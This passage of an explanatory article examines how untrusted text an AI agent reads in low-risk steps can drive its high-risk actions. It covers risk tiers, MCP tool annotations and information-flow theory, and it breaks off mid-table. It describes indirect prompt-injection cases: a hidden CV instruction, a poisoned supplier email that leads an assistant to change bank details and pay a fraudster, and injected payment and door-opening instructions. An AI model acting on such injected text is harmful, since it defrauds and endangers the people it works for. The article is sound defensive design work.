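# How low-risk work by an AI model can influence its high-risk actions

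## One model for many kinds of action

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, where it can call tools and read their results. The tools may search a mailbox, edit a file, send a message or move money. Many organisations use one model for all of these, so the model that summarises a customer's email may issue that customer a refund a minute later. Designers usually sort an agent's actions into tiers by how much harm a wrong action could do and how hard it is to undo, and put stricter checks on the higher tiers. These checks apply to actions, but the model reads the same accumulated text before proposing any action, so text from a low-risk step, such as opening an email, can influence a high-risk one, such as making a payment.

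### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It reads text as a sequence of short units called tokens and repeatedly predicts the next token until its output is complete. To let a model act, developers give it descriptions of tools, which are ordinary software functions, and of the arguments each tool takes. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes this arrangement as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations and the model determines when to call them and with what arguments. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request with a tool's name and arguments, which the surrounding software may execute.

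A typical task goes through the following steps:

1. A user makes a request. The software sends it to the model, along with the developer's standing instructions and the list of tools.
2. The model reads all of this text, which is its context.
3. The model either answers the user or proposes a tool call.
4. The software executes the call or refuses it.
5. The software adds the result to the context and sends everything back to the model, which continues from step 2 until it gives a final answer.

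An operator can intervene at the fourth step, except with web search and a few other tools. Anthropic runs the code for those tools on its own servers, and the operator's application usually receives the calls only after they have run.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, expresses the loop mathematically. A model *M* takes a list of messages *h* and a set of tools *F*, and returns either a tool call or a reply. If *M* returns a call *c* and the tool returns a result *r*, the software in a basic agent appends both to the list, so the next decision is *M*(*h* + *c* + *r*, *F*). The result *r* is then an input to every later decision in the task, whether it concerns another search or a bank transfer.

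This accumulation happens because the models keep no memory between requests. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, with every new message the company's coding agent sends the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), notes about the project, and every prior message and tool result. An email that an agent opened at its second step is still in the context at its thirtieth, unless the software has removed it or replaced the history with a summary.

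### Why one model does all the work

Cost is one reason to use the same model throughout a task. Providers cache the part of a context they have already processed, and Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) puts the price of cached tokens at 10% of the normal input price. Each model has its own cache, so an operator who switches models halfway through a task pays for the whole history again. Anthropic advises against switching mid-task.

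Using one model for a whole task can also save money, though it doesn't always. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on 500 real software issues and switched between a cheap model and a stronger one at seven different points. When the stronger model took over with the full history, it recovered only 47% of the quality gap between the two for a pair of Claude models, and 36% for a pair of GPT models. For the Claude pair, this cost $1.61 per task, more than twice the $0.72 that the stronger model cost when it did the whole job. When the cheap model instead continued the stronger model's work, it kept 50% of the quality advantage for Claude and 79% for GPT, at a lower cost than using the stronger model throughout.

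Ganz and colleagues did not design the same experiment to study safety, but another of its results is relevant to it. The stronger model did better when the researchers deleted the weaker model's history and kept only its code edits, with recovery rising to 64% for Claude and 84% for GPT. Even without an attacker, text left over from earlier work apparently held back a more capable model. This suggests that an operator who switches to a better model for the important step but keeps the old context has not removed the influence of the earlier work.

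A single agent is also simpler. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends getting as much as possible out of one agent before adding others, because extra agents bring complexity and overhead. But it says that a smaller model may be enough for simple retrieval, and that developers may need to split the work when an agent keeps choosing the wrong tool.

Finally, many tasks mix reading and acting in ways that are hard to separate. A user might ask an agent to check whether any new email requests a meeting and, if so, to put the meeting in the calendar. A fixed list of tool calls won't work, because the right actions depend on what the emails contain. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data dependent. In AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent's work in four settings, they found that data-dependent tasks made up 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of those in the messaging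 application Slack, but only 10% of the travel tasks and 5% of the general office tasks. The benchmark's mix of tasks may not match any real workplace, but its banking tasks, where mistakes cost money, often require the agent to read before deciding what to do.

### Stricter gates for graver actions

Operators who give one agent many abilities usually put a gate in front of the more consequential tools. A gate is a check by a rule, another model or a person that a proposed action must pass before it runs. OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can only read or also write, whether its effects are reversible, which account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Operators can use a high rating to pause the agent for a further check or to bring in a human. OpenAI's examples of actions that need human oversight include cancelling orders,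 authorising large refunds and making payments.

A gate can only check the information that the software passes to it. Anthropic points out that if an agent does everything through a general command line, the software receives every action in the same form, as a string of text. A dedicated payment tool instead produces separate fields, such as payee, amount and account number, which a rule can inspect or a person can read. Anthropic therefore recommends dedicated tools for actions that need a security boundary, and says user confirmation can serve as a gate for actions that are hard to reverse.

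Matching checks to the risk of each action saves effort. An agent would be of little use if a person had to approve every email it opened, and Costa and colleagues note that frequent confirmation requests wear people out. Light checks on reading seem reasonable because reading an email moves no money, but the agent also takes in whatever the email says. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, counts both low-risk reads and high-consequence writes as tool invocations that need authorisation. It describes an email inbox as both something an agent needs permission to read and a source of hostile instructions. The issue is growing along with the supply of tools. One study cited in the review found 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, and an increasing share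 of them take actions.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types the malicious instruction into the ordinary interface. For example, a customer might tell a shop's support agent to ignore its rules and issue a refund. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes indirect prompt injection, in which the user is innocent. The attacker places the instruction in a web page, document or email that the agent reads while doing legitimate work for the user.

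*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes recruitment software that asks a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it. The model follows that sentence as an instruction, even though the recruiter supplied the CV as data.

The software labels each message by origin, such as the developer, the user or a tool, but it joins all the messages into a single string before the model reads them. The labels become tokens among the others, so the model cannot simply ignore instructions that appear in the wrong place. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces the vulnerability to this mixing of developers' instructions with third-party data without a reliable way to preserve the boundary between them.

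Attackers have long inserted commands into database queries by typing them into forms, a technique known as SQL injection. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the data separately so that the database never executes the data. David C explains that a language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can make attacks harder by training models to prioritise genuine instructions or by marking which passages are data, but neither measure creates a boundary that the software enforces. David C therefore prefers to regard the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges can induce to act on their behalf. He doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

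Prompt injection can do more harm through an agent with tools than through a chatbot. *AgentSys* (2026) notes that agents can access files, run code and use outside services, and that an attacker can easily plant the same text on many pages and wait for agents to fetch it. Security researcher Ariel Fogel said in a conference talk that a successful injection used to produce a bad answer but can now set off a chain of real actions (Poireault, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, 2026).

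It is less certain how often this happens in practice. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first in the August 2026 edition of a widely used list of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, for the third time running, but the ranking is a judgement about danger and is little evidence of frequency. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* noted that relatively few cases had been recorded.

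### An office assistant pays an invoice

A hypothetical office assistant at a small building firm runs on one model and has three tiers of action. In the low tier, it opens and summarises mail from suppliers with no gate. In the middle tier, it drafts replies and saves notes in the firm's supplier files, and a simple rule checks that the drafts remain unsent and that each note is in the right file. In the high tier, it changes suppliers' bank details and pays invoices. Rules compare each invoice with the firm's order and the account number with the one on file, and a clerk must approve every action in this tier.

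One Monday, the clerk asks the assistant to go through the supplier mail, note anything new and pay whatever is due. A timber merchant has sent an invoice for £8,400. The assistant opens the email, summarises it, saves a note with the amount and due date, and proposes a payment. The amount matches the order, and the account matches the one on file. The clerk approves the payment, and the software pays the merchant.

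The email influenced this payment as well. The assistant took the amount from it and would not have proposed a payment without it. This influence was acceptable because the firm compared the amount with its own order before any money moved.

Now suppose a criminal has gained access to the merchant's mailbox, and the same email contains one more sentence, which says the merchant has changed banks and gives a new account number. The clerk makes the same request.

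| What the assistant does | Tier | What the firm checks | Where the false number is afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens and summarises the email | Low | Nothing | In the assistant's context |
| Saves a note about the new account | Middle | The note is in the right file | In the firm's own records |
| Proposes a change of bank details | High | The supplier exists, the number is valid, the clerk approves | In place of the genuine number |
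| Proposes the payment | High | Amount matches the order, account matches the file, the clerk approves | On a transfer of £8,400 |

Because the assistant changed the file one step earlier, the last check compares the false number with itself and is less strict than it looks. The clerk sees a familiar supplier, a correct amount and a reason that cites the firm's own notes.

An email can mislead the model with a plain false statement and no instructions, so a filter that looks only for prompt injection might not catch it. People fall for such statements too. *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026), published by ICAEW, the English and Welsh accountants' institute, describes an Australian construction firm that paid a AU$900,000 invoice in 2024. The invoice came from the supplier's real email address, but criminals had broken into the supplier's system and changed the account details.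 The firm's bank later recovered most of the money. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put 2025 losses from business email compromise, the wider category of such fraud, at $3 billion. These frauds targeted people, so they don't show how often agents make the same mistake, but they do show that an agent with access to supplier mail and a payment tool is likely to receive emails of this kind.

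One simple remedy, which David C takes from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to reduce a model's privileges to those of any party whose information it processes. An assistant that had read a supplier's email could then do only what the firm would let the supplier do, which should not include editing the firm's payment records. The rule would have stopped the fraud, but it would also have stopped the honest payment on the ordinary Monday, because the assistant had read supplier email then too. Paying those invoices is the job the firm wanted the assistant to do.

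A less drastic remedy has to distinguish between the two payments. The assistant's actions alone offer little help, because the firm sometimes wants bank details changed and invoices paid. The difference lies in the history of the account number. It passed a check on the location of a note, a check on its format, a comparison with a file that already contained it, and two approvals by a clerk who had no reason to look at the original email. No one confirmed it with the merchant, for example by calling a telephone number that the firm already had. The remedy therefore has to consider which checks any text that ends up in a consequential action has passed, and which it should have passed.

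## Grading actions by their consequences

The checks an action has to pass should depend on what happens if the action is wrong. The building firm's assistant had three action tiers, and published schemes have from three to twelve. Most grade actions by some mix of four properties: whether anyone can reverse the action, how far its effects reach, how much value is at stake, and whether people outside the system can see it.

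### What puts an action in a tier

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully reversing an action: a complete record of the earlier state exists, the person or agent responsible can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Its scale starts with actions that have no effect (R0) and restorable actions (R1). For compensable actions (R2), a further step reaches an acceptable result at a known cost. R3 actions are hard to recover from, for example because another person has to step in, and R4 actions are irreversible.

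Even a working undo command can do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file, and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. In all four versions of the test file, restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the second writer's change.

An action's reach depends on whose property or systems it affects. *SoK* (2025), a review of trust and authorisation in agents, uses the security term "blast radius" to distinguish an action confined to a local sandbox from one that affects components across a whole system. Permissions extend an action's reach into the future. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) ranks sharing a file above sending an email because sharing gives another person ongoing access.

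Value at stake needs to be assessed separately from reversibility, because two equally reversible actions can put very different amounts at risk. A £10 payment and an £8,400 payment go through the same tool and are equally hard to recover.

Whether outsiders can see an action's effects matters because nobody can make them forget what they saw. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, has a separate class for effects where the software can restore the agent's own state but outsiders may already have seen what happened. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of a supplier who acts on an offer that an agent later withdraws. The agent succeeds in withdrawing the offer, but this doesn't undo what the supplier has already done.

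Some authors grade whole deployments instead of actions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) puts managing financial accounts in a high tier and drafting with human review in a low one. These tiers help an organisation decide how carefully to test a product, but they don't show which gate a particular call needs, because an agent that manages accounts also spends much of its time reading.

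### A scheme with three classes

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes one of the more fully specified schemes, designed for software that hides risky tools from a model until the task requires them and a trusted step has authorised their use. The scheme assigns each tool to one of three classes.

| Class | What belongs in it | Examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
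| Low | Reading, or repeatable steps that affect only the agent's working state | Searching, reading, checking, summarising | 0 |
| Medium | Changes to the user's own data that are reversible or have a small reach | Creating a draft, updating a calendar event, moving a file | 1 |
| High | Actions that are irreversible, visible to outsiders or transfer value | Sending an email, deleting or sharing a file, transferring funds | 4 |

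The software uses the weights to choose between different ways of reaching a goal. Each step costs 1, and the software adds the step's weight multiplied by λ, a number that expresses how cautious the operator wants to be:

score = number of steps + λ × sum of the weights

Among the options that would achieve the goal, the software chooses the one with the lowest score. At the default setting of λ = 2, a single deletion scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 and two reading steps score 2, so the software takes the longer but safer route.

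The weights deliberately rise more than linearly, from 1 for the medium class to 4 for the high class. If the high class had a weight of 2, one irreversible action would score 5 at the default setting and two reversible medium steps would score 6, so the software would choose the irreversible action to save a step. With a weight of 4, the irreversible action scores 9, and the software chooses the two medium steps. Iyer and Babu describe 4 as the smallest whole number that makes one high step outweigh two medium ones, although 3 would also do so. They report the same results with 3 or 5 after adjusting λ, so the exact weight matters less than the widening gap between classes.

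Two people independently labelled each tool by its reversibility, its visibility to outsiders and whether it transfers value. They disagreed about some, such as whether creating a draft is low or medium, and whether a calendar update should be high if it could move a legal deadline. The rule was to take the higher class in any dispute or borderline case, yet the published table lists the calendar tool as medium. Iyer and Babu reason that a label that is too high only adds a gate, while one that is too low can expose a dangerous tool. But an extra gate also adds to the confirmation requests that wear people out.

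### Harm done and untrusted text brought in

All of these properties describe what an action does to the world. An action also brings information back to the model, and some of that information comes from people the operator has no reason to trust. The two scales are independent, as four actions by the building firm's assistant illustrate:

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Untrusted text it brings in |
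|---|---|---|
| Looking up the firm's own order | Low | Little |
| Reading a public web page | Low | A lot |
| Paying an invoice through the bank | High | Little |
| Ordering through an unknown supplier's website | High | A lot |

Schemes that use a single scale tend to lose this distinction. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026), language models sorted tools into five levels by the scope and reversibility of their effects and the sensitivity of the data. The lowest level is for read-only tools without side effects. A tool that fetches public web pages would fit there alongside a calculator, although only the web tool can return text written by an attacker.

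Iyer and Babu address this problem with a rule separate from their three classes. A risky tool can be authorised only by a trusted step, such as a user's confirmation, and not by tools that copy or summarise outside content. When they let injected text supply the authorisation in a test, the agent called the high-risk tool the attacker had chosen in 25% of 240 trials, compared with none when the rule was followed. The high-risk labels were the same in both tests, so the protection they gave depended on preventing untrusted text from authorising tools.

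Reading can also do harm on the first scale, because a request for a web page can carry private data to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi examined 29 recorded runs in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. A rule that required approval only before writes would have paused that action in 18 runs. A rule that also treated web requests as possible disclosures once the agent had read data would have paused it in all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the stricter rule added nine approval requests to the first rule's 1,895. All the runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and replaying them can't show what the agent would have done after a pause.

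### Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. Since March 2025 it has let a tool's developer attach four yes-or-no hints, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) project describes in a blog post as a basic risk vocabulary:

- **Read-only:** the tool changes nothing.
- **Destructive:** the tool may delete or overwrite things, and doesn't only add to them.
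- **Idempotent:** repeating the same call has no further effect.
- **Open-world:** the tool deals with an unpredictable set of outside entities, as web search does.

The read-only and destructive hints belong mainly to the scale of harm, and help software decide whether to ask for confirmation before calling a tool. The open-world hint also covers what the tool might bring back, so it belongs partly to the scale of untrusted text. If a developer omits the hints, the standard's defaults are that the tool can write, make destructive changes and reach the outside world.

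Microsoft's *Information-flow control* shows how an operator could use these hints to control which tool calls run. The software always allows tools that are read-only and closed-world. It allows read-only, open-world tools only if everything in the request is public, and it may send destructive calls to a person for review. It also marks the results of open-world tools as untrusted, which is a simple form of integrity label.

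The hints still leave out much of what defines a tier, such as the amount of money involved or the number of people affected. An action can also be irreversible without being "destructive". Sending an email only adds a message, but the sender can't take it back. A closed-world tool may also return untrusted text. The Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* reference gives memory access as an example of a closed domain, and the building firm's supplier files would also qualify. After the fraudulent email, those files contained the criminal's account number.

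Waghmare and Sufi measured how much the difference in vocabulary matters. They converted the hints on 481 tools into their own five classes and compared the results with a registry in which they had graded each tool separately. The classes differed for 118 tools, and for 61 of those the difference changed whether the agent would need approval. If the registry is right, the hints were too lax for 20 of the 61 and too strict for 41. But the registry may be wrong, since a co-author who rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, agreed with it on only 75 and gave 67 a higher class.

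Many developers supply no hints. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) started 195 randomly chosen servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents, and found no annotations on 58.8% of their 2,766 tools. Trofimov and Novikov looked at 98,291 tools on servers reachable over the internet. Annotations were more common there, largely because a single publisher filled in every field on 44,227 tools. However, the destructive hint applies only to tools that are not read-only, and only 12.9% of all the tools had one that applied.

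Hints can also be false. A developer can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files, so under the standard, software should not trust a hint unless it has another reason to trust the server. Hints are also fixed, so they describe a tool the same way on every call. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April 2026, lists as an open question whether to add annotations that can change between calls.

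### Hard cases for a fixed tier

An email tool can send a lunch invitation to a colleague or a customer list to a stranger. Iyer and Babu put the tool in the high class either way, which is safe but means that even the lunch invitation must pass a gate. Owiredu-Ashley's seven-level scale gives an email a higher level if it goes to an outside address. He applies the same test to calendar events, which can also carry a message to an outsider. A designer who grades tools by name can miss that two of them have the same effect. In a trial of 55 runs without the email tool, the benchmark recorded no successful attacks, but one run still reached the attacker's address through another tool.

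Drafts usually get a low grade because someone will read them before they are sent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which has twelve classes of action, treats a draft for a person as fully reversible and a message to a customer as hard to reverse. But if another program sends everything in the drafts folder at six o'clock, saving a draft amounts to sending it, even though the agent makes the same call with the same arguments. The designer can't learn this from the tool's description or arguments, and has to know what the other program does.

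A file edit can have a similarly delayed effect. The financial services scheme treats opening a pull request, a proposal to change code, as reversible, and merging the change as only partly reversible. This works if people review the proposal. But if a company's systems automatically load a file that controls how they run, saving that file may change a deployment hours later. Restoring the old file won't undo what the systems did in the meantime. So if an edit triggers other software, Waghmare and Sufi don't let an operator lower its class because a backup exists. An edit's grade can also depend on where the file is stored. Owiredu-Ashley counts adding text to a file as irreversible in a test drive that keeps no old versions, but notes that it would be reversible in a drive that keeps them.

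Small payments can cause trouble when there are many of them. If the building firm let payments of up to £100 through without the clerk, 84 payments of £100 would move the same £8,400 as the timber merchant's invoice, and each would be in the correct tier. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns (2026)* recommends limits on the rate of calls and on total spending for actions that are safe individually but dangerous together. Different kinds of action can also combine to cause trouble. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a travel budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, and together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

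### Fixed tiers or a grade for every call

Despite these cases, fixed tiers have practical advantages over judging every call in its circumstances. A reviewer can check a finite list of tools and conditions without running the agent, nothing the agent reads can alter the list, and operators know in advance when the agent will stop and ask. Working products use fixed tiers, including Claude Code with its three permission tiers.

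*SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that such a list can't resolve. A user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the document with the payment details also contains an injected demand to pay a "service fee" to another account. The genuine and fraudulent payments use the same tool, follow the same sequence of steps and take their details from the same document. Putting payments in a high tier would stop both for approval, but it wouldn't help the approver tell them apart.

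SIEVE compares each tool call with a plan based on the user's request, and scores the calls it can't verify that way. A model's judgement of whether the action is necessary for the task makes up 70% of the score. The tool's risk, the reliability of the source, and the similarity between the request and the agent's stated reason make up 10% each. SIEVE approves calls that score at least 0.8, blocks those at 0.5 or below, and asks the user about the rest. Attackers achieved their goal in 0.34% of runs on the AgentDojo benchmark and 5.94% on AgentLure, where attacks resemble genuine evidence for the task. However, a call to the riskiest possible tool still scores 0.9 if everything else looks perfect, so SIEVE would approve a large bank transfer based mostly on one model's judgement.

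Judging each call can also produce many false alarms. The method in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) includes a language model that scores each call from the tool's name, its arguments and other extracted features. In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, an older model, the whole method missed 3.93% of risky cases but flagged 36.68% of harmless ones.

The two approaches can work together. *STARS* (2026), a study of risk scoring for agents' skills, concludes that checking a tool's capabilities in advance is still necessary but isn't enough when the danger depends on the request. Waghmare and Sufi's design covers part of this gap without relying on a model's judgement. Each tool starts in the class of its broadest effect, and written rules can lower the class for particular arguments. For example, an email might drop a class if every recipient is on the staff list, while a call that the software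 doesn't recognise goes straight to R4. These rules keep the list auditable, but they can't detect the program that empties the drafts folder unless someone has written a rule for it. It seems safest to let a model's judgement of the circumstances raise an action's tier, but to let only a written rule lower it.

Better grading would not have protected the building firm, however. The firm already placed both the change of bank details and the payment in its highest tier, and an even higher tier would only have added another approval of the same false account number.

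## What counts as a leak between tiers

The building firm had graded every action sensibly, so the fault lay in the path the false account number took to a payment. A cross-tier leak occurs when low-trust data, or the output of a low-tier step, influences a high-tier action and no authorised check has accepted that influence. Computer scientists developed the ideas behind this definition for ordinary programs, decades before anyone gave language models tools.

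### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a directory called SYSX, which also held the billing records. The compiler had permission to write to files in SYSX because it stored usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

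The compiler had the right to change the billing file, though the user didn't. According to Hardy, the compiler ran with authority from both the user who started it and the company that installed it, and had no way to specify which authority it was using for a particular file. He calls such a program a confused deputy. The firm's assistant is in a similar position. It reads mail for the clerk and has the firm's permission to change supplier records, which the criminal can't edit. Its proposal to replace an account number looks the same whether the idea came from the clerk or from an email.

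The faulty part of the compiler was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when the company gave the compiler its wider permission. Similarly, an assistant that has summarised mail harmlessly for a year becomes a confused deputy when the firm connects it to the bank, even though nobody has changed how it reads mail.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. Users would pass the compiler a capability for their own debugging file, and a user without one for the billing file would have none to pass. Capabilities limit which files a program can write to, but they don't control the content it writes. The assistant may have a good reason to update the timber merchant's record, and the harm comes from the number it enters.

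### Tracing influence through a program

To follow the number itself, a designer needs a definition of influence. According to Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), information flows from one class of data to another whenever data in the first affects the value of data in the second. Her model assigns each piece of data to a class and has a rule, written ⊕, for combining classes. A result computed from several inputs belongs to their combined class, and a program may store it in a place *b* only if the policy permits that flow, written →:

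class(*a*₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(*a*ₙ) → class(*b*)

Denning's examples concern secrecy, such as keeping medical records out of the wrong files, but the same mathematics works for trust. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) uses two levels, trusted and untrusted. Trusted data may flow into untrusted places but not the reverse, and a mixture of the two is untrusted.

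Denning also distinguishes explicit from implicit flows. In the statement "if *a* = 0 then *b* := *c*", the program copies *c* into *b* when *a* is zero, which is an explicit flow. There is also an implicit flow from *a* to *b*, even when the program copies nothing, because *a* determines whether the copying happens. The fraudulent email at the building firm has both effects. The assistant copies the account number from it, and would not have proposed changing the bank details without it. An email could also prevent an action, for example by falsely stating that an invoice has already been paid. The firm's gates would then have nothing to inspect, because they check only the actions the assistant proposes.

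Denning's rule becomes very imprecise when applied to a language model. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) point out in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* that every token in the context can contribute to the output. Measuring how much each token contributed usually requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't offer. To be safe, software therefore has to treat each output as derived from everything the model has read. Once the model has read one untrusted email, every later proposal is treated as untrusted, even if it is unrelated to the email.

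The Biba model, which dates from 1977, turns this concern into rules about who may read and change what. It gives each program and each piece of data an integrity level, which for data reflects the damage that sabotage could cause. The model has several variants, and they would treat the office assistant quite differently:

| Rule | What the assistant may read | What it may change | Result on Monday |
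|---|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | Data at its own level or higher | Data at its own level or lower | An assistant trusted with payments can't open supplier mail |
| Low-water mark | Anything, but its level drops to the lowest it has read | Data at its current level or lower | It opens the mail and then can't pay anyone |
| Ring | Anything, and its level stays fixed | Data at its own level or lower | It opens the mail and pays, and has to judge for itself what to believe |

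The strict rule and the low-water mark both guarantee that information never ends up at a higher level than where it started, however many programs it passes through. Under the strict rule, a program can read only things at its own level or above, and change only things at its own level or below. Information therefore can't rise at any step, so saving the false number as a note and reading it back later would not make it trustworthy.

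The ring rule offers no such guarantee, and it is the closest to how most agents work. Kim and colleagues observe that agents by default have access to all their tools at all times, even after reading an attacker's text. The low-water mark has the same effect and the same drawback as David C's proposal to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever supplied its information. Once a program's level falls, it stays down until someone restarts the program, so opening a newsletter would stop the assistant from paying invoices for the rest of the session.

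### Noninterference and endorsement

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed a stricter standard that doesn't depend on any particular mechanism. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does with certain commands affects what the second group sees. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, expresses this as a comparison of two runs. Take a sequence of actions α, delete (or "purge") all the actions of those who should have no influence, run the system again, and compare the results of a final action *a*:

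test(α, *a*) = test(purge(α), *a*)

If the results are always the same, the deleted actions had no influence. To apply the test to the office assistant, one would run Monday's task with and without the timber merchant's email and compare the high-tier proposals. Since a model's output can vary between identical runs, one would need to run each version many times and compare how often each proposal appears.

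The fraudulent email fails the test, because without it the assistant would not propose new bank details. The honest invoice also fails, because without it there would be no payment. A more informative test is to change only the account number in each email. On the honest Monday, a different number would not match the one on file and no money would go to it, whereas on the fraudulent Monday the money would go to whatever number the email contained.

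A total ban on influence would therefore stop the firm from paying its bills. Askarov and Myers call noninterference "too rigid", and Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017) find it too restrictive for real systems. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) tested their own system, which checks the flow of information through an agent's whole plan before executing any of it. The checks reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks the agent completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because they rejected plans in which a more trusted action used less trusted data, which many legitimate tasks require.

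Endorsement is a deliberate, authorised decision to treat low-trust data as fit for a higher-tier use. It lets designers accept some influence without accepting all of it. Askarov and Myers describe a service that holds back new data until an embargo ends. If the service relies on the time stated in a request, anyone can get the data early by stating a later time. The service can instead endorse the stated time only after checking that it is in the past, and then use it to decide what to release. The requester still influences the decision, but only within limits the designer has chosen.

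The firm's comparison of the £8,400 with its own order is an endorsement of this kind, but it covers only the amount, not whether the account number is genuine. The comparison works only because the email can't alter the order. The check on the account number wasn't independent of the email in this way, but a call to the merchant would have been.

It is less obvious whether the clerk's approval was an endorsement. The clerk was authorised to approve the new bank details and did so deliberately, but nothing on the screen showed that the number came from an email, so the clerk did not knowingly accept the email's influence. An approval should count as an endorsement only if the approver knows which values came from a low-trust source. The fraud was therefore a cross-tier leak, even though it passed two approvals.

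Rushby describes a formal counterpart to endorsement, in which policies allow information to pass from one part of a system to another only through a designated component. For example, messages may leave an encryption controller only through the encryption device, except for address headers, which may use a bypass. An earlier action may influence a later output only if the designated component has acted in between. For the building firm, a supplier's email could affect bank details only through a confirmation with the supplier. Rushby notes that specifying what the designated components must do is a separate problem. Requiring the firm to confirm bank details, for instance, doesn't ensure that the confirmation can detect a false number.

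Cecchetti and colleagues identify another drawback of permitting exceptions. With noninterference, a designer can combine secure parts and know that the whole is secure, but this guarantee no longer holds once the designer permits exceptions. At each endorsement, the firm's safety depends on the quality of one check.

### Actions the request did not need

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, start from the user's request and not from the origin of the data. In this paper, which introduces a rule-based defence called SEAgent, they define privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set needed to fulfil the request. If *q* is the request, *T*(*q*) is that set and τ is something the agent does, then τ is an escalation when

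τ ∉ *T*(*q*)

An action in this definition is either a tool call, including its arguments, or a message to another agent.

Ji and colleagues illustrate escalation with a smart home in which guests may leave messages, but only the owner may open the front door or give others access. In one case, the owner asks the agent to read recent messages, and a guest's instruction to open the door reaches the model along with the request. Reading messages doesn't require opening the door, so doing so is an escalation.

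In another case, the owner asks the agent to give their daughter access and says that her ID is in a recent message. An attacker has added text to the message that supplies the attacker's ID instead. The agent takes the two steps the owner wanted, reading the message and granting access, but it gives the access to the attacker. The definition covers this case because it includes each action's arguments, and the only grant of access in the minimal set is the one to the daughter's ID.

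Nobody has this set when the agent runs, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge. They describe it as defined by an oracle, an imaginary observer who knows the right answer. To detect the wrong ID, the software would already have to know the daughter's ID, in which case the owner would not have needed to refer to the message. The same problem arises in every data-dependent task, since the necessary actions depend on text the agent hasn't read yet. There may also be several equally small sets. If the firm can pay the merchant by card or by bank transfer, neither payment is strictly necessary.

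The definition also ignores tiers, so opening one email too many counts as an escalation, just as opening the front door does. It is most useful for judging an agent afterwards, because a benchmark's designers decide which actions are correct and can count the actions that fall outside that set. A running agent needs a criterion that can be applied without knowing the right answer in advance. The definition of a cross-tier leak comes closer to this, because software can record where an account number came from and which checks it passed without knowing whether the number is genuine.

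Judging actions by their purpose alone can also miss a leak. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a cooking assistant whose user asks it to order ingredients for dinner. The recipe page contains an instruction to use a particular payment card. Buying the ingredients serves the request, but Siu and colleagues count following that instruction as a violation because only the user should choose the card. Yet their own formula would allow it, because the formula lets agents follow recipes by accepting instructions from an unauthenticated source whenever the resulting action serves the task. By the standard of endorsement, the choice of card is a leak until the user approves it or an authorised rule allows it, however useful the purchase is.

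### Leaks and other failures

Several other failures can produce the same wrong payment or email as a cross-tier leak, but they have different causes and so need different remedies. Each can also coincide with a leak, as these examples from the building firm show:

| Failure | Example | When it is also a cross-tier leak |
|---|---|---|
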